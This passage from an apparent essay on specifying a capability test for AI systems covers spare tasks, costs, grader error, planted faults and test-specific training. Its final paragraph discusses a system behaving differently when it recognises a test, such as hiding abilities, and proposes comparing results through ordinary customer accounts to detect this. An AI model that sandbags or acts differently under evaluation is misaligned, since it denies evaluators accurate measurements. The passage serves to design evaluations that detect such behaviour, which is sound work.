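The organisers also prepare ten spare tasks per domain and number them. If a task leaks before the round, the next spare from the same domain replaces it. If more than 40 leak, the round is void. These rules prevent anyone from choosing which tasks to drop after seeing the scores. A system that passes 330 of the 400 tasks does not meet the criterion, but it would meet it with 330 out of 390 if someone deleted ten of the tasks it had failed.

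The criterion expires after three years, because jobs, software and what an adult can learn in a day all change. If no system has passed by then, the verdict is "not met by the deadline". Any earlier pass stands. A new version of the test gets a new name, so that nobody confuses it with the old one.

A second organisation, named at the start, holds copies of the procedures and takes over if the organiser shuts down. If neither organisation holds a round for a year, the criterion ends as "unresolved" and any bets on it are cancelled. The organiser can't change the rules during a round, which answers the question of who may revise a standard, raised in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*.

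### Attacks on the specification

Cost is the most obvious objection. The table is based on the assumption that the organisers commission 600 candidate tasks and use 450 of them, including those in the ninth domain.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the candidate tasks | 16 hours each at $50 an hour | $480,000 |
| Screening them | Three people per task at $300 each, plus $50 to grade each result | $630,000 |
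| Human baseline | Two people per task at $300 each | $270,000 |
| Grading the baseline and one system | 1,350 pieces of work, three graders each, at $50 per grader | $202,500 |
| Total | | $1,582,500 |

Bonuses, software and the cost of running the system would be extra. This is expensive but not unheard of. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate of about $2 million for CUAD, a set of 510 labelled contracts. Grading another system in the same round would cost only $67,500, so several developers could split the cost. The specification is therefore still practical for settling an important claim once, but too expensive for routinely testing every new model. Writing and screening the tasks would also take months, by which time the developer might have a newer system.

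Disagreement between graders is a bigger problem. If three graders are as reliable as GDPval's experts appear to be, their majority verdict is wrong about 8% of the time. If they are also as likely to reject good work as to accept bad work, a system that does 85% of the tasks properly would score about 79% and fail. It would need to do about 90% properly to have an even chance of passing. Random errors therefore make the test stricter, so a pass would still be convincing, but a narrow failure would be weak evidence that the system falls short.

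Graders could also all be fooled by polished work. If they accepted all good work and 30% of bad work, a system with a true rate of only 77% would have an even chance of passing. To catch this, the organisers mix in pieces in which they have planted serious faults, such as a wrong formula in a tidy budget, and void the round if panels accept more than 10% of those pieces. If panels accepted 10% of bad work, a system would need a true rate of 82% for an even chance of passing, which is above the bar. With this check, the specification still works, provided that the planted faults resemble the ones that systems really make.

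A developer could also train a model on thousands of invented companies and rule books. The random sample gives some protection against this, because the developer would have to prepare the model for the whole range of remote work, and a model prepared successfully could do most of these tasks. The specification therefore supports the claim that a system can do this work, but gives weaker support to the claim that it can learn unfamiliar work as a person does. The runs without training material show whether the system uses the rule book, but not how much practice it needed to become good at using rule books. Only the ninth domain tests that, and 50 tasks from one domain are limited evidence about everything else.

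Finally, a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. It might work more carefully than it does for ordinary customers, or hide some of its abilities. The organisers can send a random half of the tasks through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results. With 200 tasks in each half and a success rate of around 85%, a gap of ten points would be nearly three standard errors. The comparison would also expose a developer that gave the evaluators a better version than its customers get. But a capable model may recognise that a ferry company with no trace on the web is probably part of a test, which would affect both halves equally. A pass would still count, because the claim is about what the system *can* do, and it did the work. A failure would be inconclusive, since nobody could tell whether the system was unable to do the tasks or chose not to.
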